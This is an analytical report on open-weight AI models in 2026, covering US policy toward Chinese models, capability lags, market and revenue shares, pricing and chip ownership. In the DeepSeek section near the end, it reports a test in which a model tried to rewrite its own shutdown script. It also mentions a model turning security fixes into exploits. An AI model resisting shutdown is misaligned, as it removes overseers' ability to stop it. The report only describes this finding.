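The government has not banned Chinese open models. In August it completed a framework for cooperating with developers before they release powerful models. The framework states that it does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not responded to the distillation claims by putting any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist.

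Congress was considering narrower limits. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models and software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would apply similar rules to the Defense Department. The section lists ten developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and also covers models that others derive from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. Neither measure had become law by mid-October.

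These bills could affect many American companies that have never dealt with a Chinese developer. Under the defence bill, the Pentagon could not buy Harvey's Tenet, because Harvey built it on Kimi K3. The bill may not cover Inkling, which Thinking Machines fine-tuned on some of Kimi K2.5's answers, because it applies only to models that derive "substantially" from a restricted one. Companies that hope for government contracts may avoid Chinese base models, which would help American alternatives such as Nemotron and Beam.

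On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced limits on using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips. Kratsios accused Moonshot of having this kind of access in Thailand.

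The rule could matter more to future releases than a ban on downloads would. If Moonshot pretrained K3 on as much text as K2 and K2.5 combined, the run would have taken more than two months on 10,000 H100 chips at Olmo 3's training speed. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* attributes that future to both the rule and American developers' efforts to stop distillation. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips of its own to build stronger models than the United States does. If he is right, Chinese developers will probably release large models less often or release smaller ones.

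The rule also gives them a stronger reason to publish the weights of the models they do finish, because they will depend more on foreign hosts to reach customers, as Moonshot did with K3. A chip shortage could therefore reduce the number of strong Chinese models without making the rest closed.

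## Does release spread capability or concentrate it?

Companies need different resources to train a leading model, run it, adapt it or earn money from it, so a few companies can dominate one of these activities while thousands take part in another. All four depend on how good the open models are, because releasing weights spreads little new capability if the best closed models are years ahead.

### Measuring the lag in months

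The best open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are estimates, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

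The 5% threshold is generous because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When the researchers required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released five months earlier.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the lag between closed and open models. It uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale, to find the first public closed model that matched each open one. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model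 appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Raschka's rule resembles Epoch's stricter one, but the apparent improvement from six months to 93 days may come partly from the choice of index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis' main index and put Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind in June. CAISI, an American government institute that tests AI models, found the same model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Even when the lag is short, the gap in ability can be large if closed models are improving quickly. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the main index, and the best closed model scored 60.

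Open models are further behind in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and open models about seven months behind in understanding photos of furniture assembly. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 lagged by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. A model that is months behind can still be dangerous in cybersecurity. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

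Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Nagle and Yue found that open models took 27 weeks to match the best closed model on graduate-level science questions in early 2024, but 13 weeks in early 2025. Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose slightly, from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four months in 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models took half as long to catch up in each new era. But it measures the time taken to match the first closed model of each era, which is no longer the leader by the time open models match it. Open developers may be copying each breakthrough faster while closed developers keep moving ahead.

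### Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 55

At its launch in October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' main index, which combines ten tests. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) compares this with scores of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), Artificial Analysis expected the gap between the best open and closed models to fall from 12 points to 3 once Moonshot published the weights.

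The gap soon widened again. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the model's score at 46 to 47 in early December, 11 to 12 points behind the closed leaders. The drop from 55 probably reflects a new version of the index, since Artificial Analysis periodically changes the tests. Raschka's figures, which don't have this problem, also show a clear gap, with Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points above K3.1 Pro.

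Similar test scores also don't guarantee similar results at work. Arena, a website that compares models, ranks them on more than 17,500 long tasks that users gave to AI agents. 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open models but thirteenth overall. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones.

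The price per token can also be misleading. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If a model costs half as much per token but needs 72% more tokens, the customer saves only 14% on output.

The largest omission from these comparisons is unreleased models, because Epoch and Raschka can compare only models with public scores. Epoch points out that leading companies sometimes keep their best models private for safety or commercial reasons. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for three months before its release, K3.1 Pro's real lag would be about six months. A closed developer can use an unreleased model for its own research before anyone else has access to it.

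### Who can train, run and adapt a leading model

Epoch's data include estimates of the number of operations used to train some models. The next table adds what those operations would cost at Olmo 3's rate. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Cost at Olmo 3's rate | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $920 million | 147.4 |
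| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $121 million | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $11 million | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came out half a year after Grok 4 and slightly outscored it with about 1/86 of the computation. Catching up therefore takes much less computation than leading, partly because a later developer can use published designs, better data and perhaps the leader's own answers. As a result, several companies can train a model that is a few months behind, but hardly anyone else can. All the heavily used models in Nagle and Yue's data, open or closed, came from companies rather than universities, non-profits or individuals. They also found that most of the strongest open models of 2025 came from just four Chinese developers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI.

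Many more companies can run a leading model than can train one. In September 2025, customers on OpenRouter could get DeepSeek-V3 from 16 hosts, but GPT-5 only from OpenAI and Microsoft. Five sellers offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set the price. Size still limits who can run the best open models, since K3.1 Pro needs the same kind of eight-chip server as K3. People with a single good graphics card have to wait longer, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for such a card trailed the best closed models by a year or less.

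Adapting a model is the most widespread of the four activities. Qwen alone has more than 150,000 derivatives, but most of this work starts from a few models. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads.

### A fifth of the tokens, 4% of the revenue

The best-known evidence on earnings comes from a study by Nagle and Yue. They collected daily OpenRouter data between May and September 2025, including the tokens each model processed and the price each host charged. They estimated revenue using each model's lowest available price, and added test scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

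Open models handled 20.67% of tokens on average but brought in only 4.18% of revenue. Most of the difference comes from their price, which averaged 15.66% of the price of closed models:

Open share of revenue = (20.67 × 0.1566) ÷ (20.67 × 0.1566 + 79.33) = 3.9%

In the week of 14 September, customers spent about $2.7 million on Anthropic's models, $831,000 on Google's, $359,000 on OpenAI's and $348,000 on xAI's. They spent $76,000 on DeepSeek's, the most for any open developer. Anthropic's models accounted for 62% of spending, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, was about 4,370. Open models accounted for 4% of spending, and their developers earned even less because much of that revenue went to the hosts.

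Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could save by switching to open models. For each closed model and each week from June to August, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a given test. When they found one, they assumed all of the closed model's use would move to it. For example, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat GPT-4.1 on science and programming questions and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1.

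Total spending on OpenRouter fell by 57% to 80%, depending on the test and on how they chose between several suitable open models. They applied the median, 70.6%, to an estimate of the whole market for 2025:

$35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion a year

The actual saving would be much smaller. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, that companies build and refine whole systems around a closed model. The estimate leaves out the cost of changing those systems. It also assumes that a model with a higher test score is at least as useful. Cloutier and colleagues dispute this for 2025, writing that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work. They think newer models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

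Some customers also have mistaken reasons to stay with closed models. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed an open model would reveal their data to competitors, which is not true when a company runs the model on its own machines. Others may not know that a cheaper model has become good enough. Nagle and Yue could not tell how much of the missing demand for open models came from such mistakes and how much from sensible caution.

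### Does OpenRouter represent the market?

OpenRouter handled between 0.3% and 1.06% of the market, depending on how Nagle and Yue estimated its total size. It makes switching between models easy, so it probably attracts people who are unusually willing to try open ones. Its data also leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Nagle and Yue therefore think open models' true share was even lower than 20%.

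But OpenRouter also misses open models that companies run themselves or customise. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that Fireworks, which mostly runs custom models, processes twice as many tokens as OpenAI's service for developers did in March 2026. The comparison covers one company's service in a different month, but it suggests OpenRouter's data could seriously underestimate how much people use open weights.

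The 20% figure is also out of date. The Open Source Initiative repeated it in August 2026, citing Mozilla, although it matches Nagle and Yue's result from a year earlier. In the same article, the Initiative says use of the most popular open models grew by more than 90% in June 2026. By 11 October, Chinese models had been ahead of American ones on OpenRouter for 24 weeks in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026). Most of the popular Chinese models are open, so open models probably now handle far more than a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens.

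Their share of revenue may have changed much less. Even with half of all tokens, open models would earn only about 14% of revenue if they still cost 15.66% as much as closed ones. Company accounts allow another rough check:

| Company | Annualised sales in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fireworks | Over $1 billion |
| Together | Over $1.15 billion (bookings) |
| Baseten | $600 million |
| Moonshot | $300 million |
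| Total for the four | About $3 billion |
| Anthropic | Over $65 billion |

The four companies that depend on open weights have about 4.5% of the combined revenue. Adding OpenAI would lower this share, while adding Alibaba, DeepSeek and the large cloud companies' sales of open models would raise it. Anthropic's revenue also includes subscriptions, which Nagle and Yue did not study. Still, given these figures, open models' share of revenue is probably well below their share of use.

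### How a free model limits the price of a closed one

Alderson argues in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that open models can affect prices even when few people use them. He draws on the theory of contestable markets, in which a company keeps its prices down because customers could easily leave. He compares open models to generic drugs, which force the makers of branded drugs to cut prices or develop something better.

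A customer deciding whether to leave a closed model compares three things: the price of the open model, the value of the closed model's better answers, and the cost of switching. Together they set a limit:

Highest closed price = open price + value of better answers + switching cost

Suppose a company uses a billion tokens a month. An open model costs $1 per million tokens, and a closed model's better answers save $2 of staff time per million. Rewriting and testing the company's software for the open model would cost $12,000, or $1 per million tokens over a year's use.

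| Situation | Open price | Value of better answers | Switching cost | Highest closed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| A better open model comes out | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Hosts halve their prices | $0.50 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $3.50 |
| Open releases stop for a year while closed models improve | $1.00 | $6.00 | $1.00 | $8.00 |

If the closed model costs $3.90 per million tokens, the company keeps using it and doesn't use the open model. If the work is worth $10 per million tokens to the company, a closed developer with no competition could charge up to $10. Compared with that price, the open model would save the company $6.10 per million tokens, even though it wouldn't appear in any usage statistics.

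Real developers can't set a separate price for each customer. They may keep the price high for customers who need the best answers and lose those with simpler work, or offer customers with simpler work a cheaper model. Closed developers also compete with one another, so even without open models the price would be closer to the next-best closed model's price than to $10.

Nagle and Yue tried to estimate what open models were already worth by calculating what would happen if their users switched to the cheapest closed model of equal or better quality. Spending across the market would rise by only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, because some closed models are also cheap. But the calculation assumes closed models' prices would stay the same, so it omits the effect Alderson describes. If closed developers could raise prices by 5% without open competition, their customers would pay another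 $1.7 billion a year.

Actual prices give the argument mixed support. Prices for closed models stayed fairly steady within each model family between May and September 2025, even though strong open models such as Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b came out in that period. Customers who stayed with closed models paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. Many of them must have thought that better answers and avoiding a switch were worth the higher price, or else they did not know about the alternatives.

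Prices have moved more since then. At eight input tokens for every output token, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $7.22 per million tokens in March 2026. Willison's comparison implies that Opus 5.5, a stronger model, cost $5.78 in October, 20% less. K3.1 Pro costs $2.89, half as much as Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Cynthia Zhang, an investor who spoke to Yicai Global, says a leading American model is very profitable for only about six months before its price starts to fall. Open models take about that long to catch up on Epoch's stricter test. But competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or cheaper computing, could have produced the same price cuts.

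Open models are also becoming more expensive, which weakens the limit they place on closed models' prices. In July 2026, Tunguz (2026) found that the median leading open model cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, although the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less. This comparison isn't weighted by use, so it can't be compared directly with the 84% average of 2025. But it suggests that developers of the best open models now charge more for them, and a fee like Moonshot's for hosting K3 would raise prices further. The effect on closed prices is probably strongest for routine work that a small, cheap model can do.

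### Who owns the chips

Critics can accept that open weights lower prices and still argue that releasing them concentrates power. Customers with the largest bills save the most, and much of what hosts earn goes to chip owners.

Most of the recent spending on AI computing comes from the largest technology companies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate of $520 billion for spending on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than 1% of the American economy. Few other companies can spend on that scale, though these totals include buildings and power equipment and don't show what share of the world's chips each company owns.

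The effect on training is easier to calculate. At Olmo 3's training speed, a developer with 10,000 H100 chips could repeat Kimi K2.5's training in about 22 days, but would need more than five years to repeat Grok 4's. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with the equivalent of a million H100s, could repeat Kimi K2.5's in under six hours and Grok 4's in 19 days. Its owner can therefore try many more ideas and benefit more from a free design.

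A shortage of chips also makes their owners more powerful. Epoch's researchers find that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, hosts will have little reason to cut prices, because each can sell everything its chips produce. Free weights would still let customers choose among many hosts, but those hosts would all be competing for the same chips.

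Companies that own many AI chips can also sell access to models and develop their own. Amazon rents out servers and sells access to Kimi K3, and on 1 December it published its own open-weight model, Ergo. Ergo gives customers an American alternative to Kimi but also makes them more dependent on a company that already owns much of the hardware.

### Will the releases continue?

Hosts, researchers and companies like Harvey need someone to keep publishing strong models. If the releases stopped, people could still use the models they had, but those would fall further behind each month. Closed developers could then raise their prices, as in the last row of the pricing example. Alderson worries that a handful of American and Chinese companies would control the whole market.

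Alderson wrote after Meta had kept the first Muse Spark closed and Alibaba had begun to offer some of its best models only through its own service. Epoch lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as one example. Both companies have since released large models under licences that restrict hosting companies. So Alderson was right that terms would become stricter, but the releases have not stopped. Thinking Machines, Reflection and Amazon have also started publishing large models since July.

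The evidence of a slowdown is stronger for China. According to 佘, Chinese developers other than Moonshot launched only smaller, faster "Flash" models between late July and late October. Alibaba published the weights of its large Qwen3.8 model in August, but had already previewed it in July. Three months is too short to prove a trend, and some companies may have been preparing their next large model. EconoTimes reported in late November that American limits on computing power could delay new models from Zhipu AI and Moonshot, pushing GLM-5.5 from November into 2027.

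DeepSeek may also start to withhold some models for safety reasons. On 3 December it published a policy that requires separate approvals to offer a model online and to release its weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Downloaded models lack the filters on DeepSeek's service. In a recent outside test, one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

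The policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three risk levels, and 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) gives the rule for each:

| Level | The model's ability in a dangerous field | Can DeepSeek release the weights? |
|---|---|---|
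| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Yes, after routine tests |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading models | Only after a further risk analysis |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading models | No, unless the analysis documents a sufficient safety margin |

Under these rules, the models that would most narrow the gap with closed developers are the hardest to release. DeepSeek could still publish a model that leads in mathematics or writing, but models that are good at programming are often good at hacking too, so a leading coding model might reach L3. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, and the exception for a safety margin could allow it to publish even its strongest models. It is unclear whether the policy still applies, because DeepSeek had removed the file from its website by the next day.
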